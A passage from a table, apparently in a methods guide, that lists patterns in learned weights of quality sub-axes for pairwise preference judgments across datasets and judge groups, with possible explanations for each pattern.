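| The scorer's ratings rise more steeply with human ratings in one dataset than in the other | The scorer uses its scale differently, and the judges may or may not differ too |
| Random halves of one dataset give very different weights | There are too few pairs, or the sub-axes overlap too much |
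| A planted artefact keeps its weight after the mark becomes random | The test has too little data or contains an error, so other stable weights mean little |
| Two groups judge the same pairs and their weights differ | The groups have different judging rules, or they understood the question differently |
| One group judges two sets of pairs and its weights differ | The preference depends on the setting, the judging rule isn't a weighted sum, a sub-axis is missing, the scorer changed, or one set has an artefact |
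| The weights differ, but the retained gain is close to 100% | Overlapping sub-axes can replace each other, or the differences affect few predicted winners |
| The weights are stable, but transferred and in-domain accuracy are both lower than in the first dataset | The choices are noisier, or the responses are closer in quality |
| In-domain weights beat equal weights, but transferred weights do worse than equal weights | The first dataset has an artefact, or the judges or tasks really differ |
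| The weights are stable, but edits don't move the choices | Both datasets share an artefact, the sub-axis stands in for an unscored quality, a label leaks into the scores, or the edits failed |
| The weights are stable, and larger weights go with larger effects of edits | The judges share a preference, or they share a mistake, such as taking confidence for accuracy |
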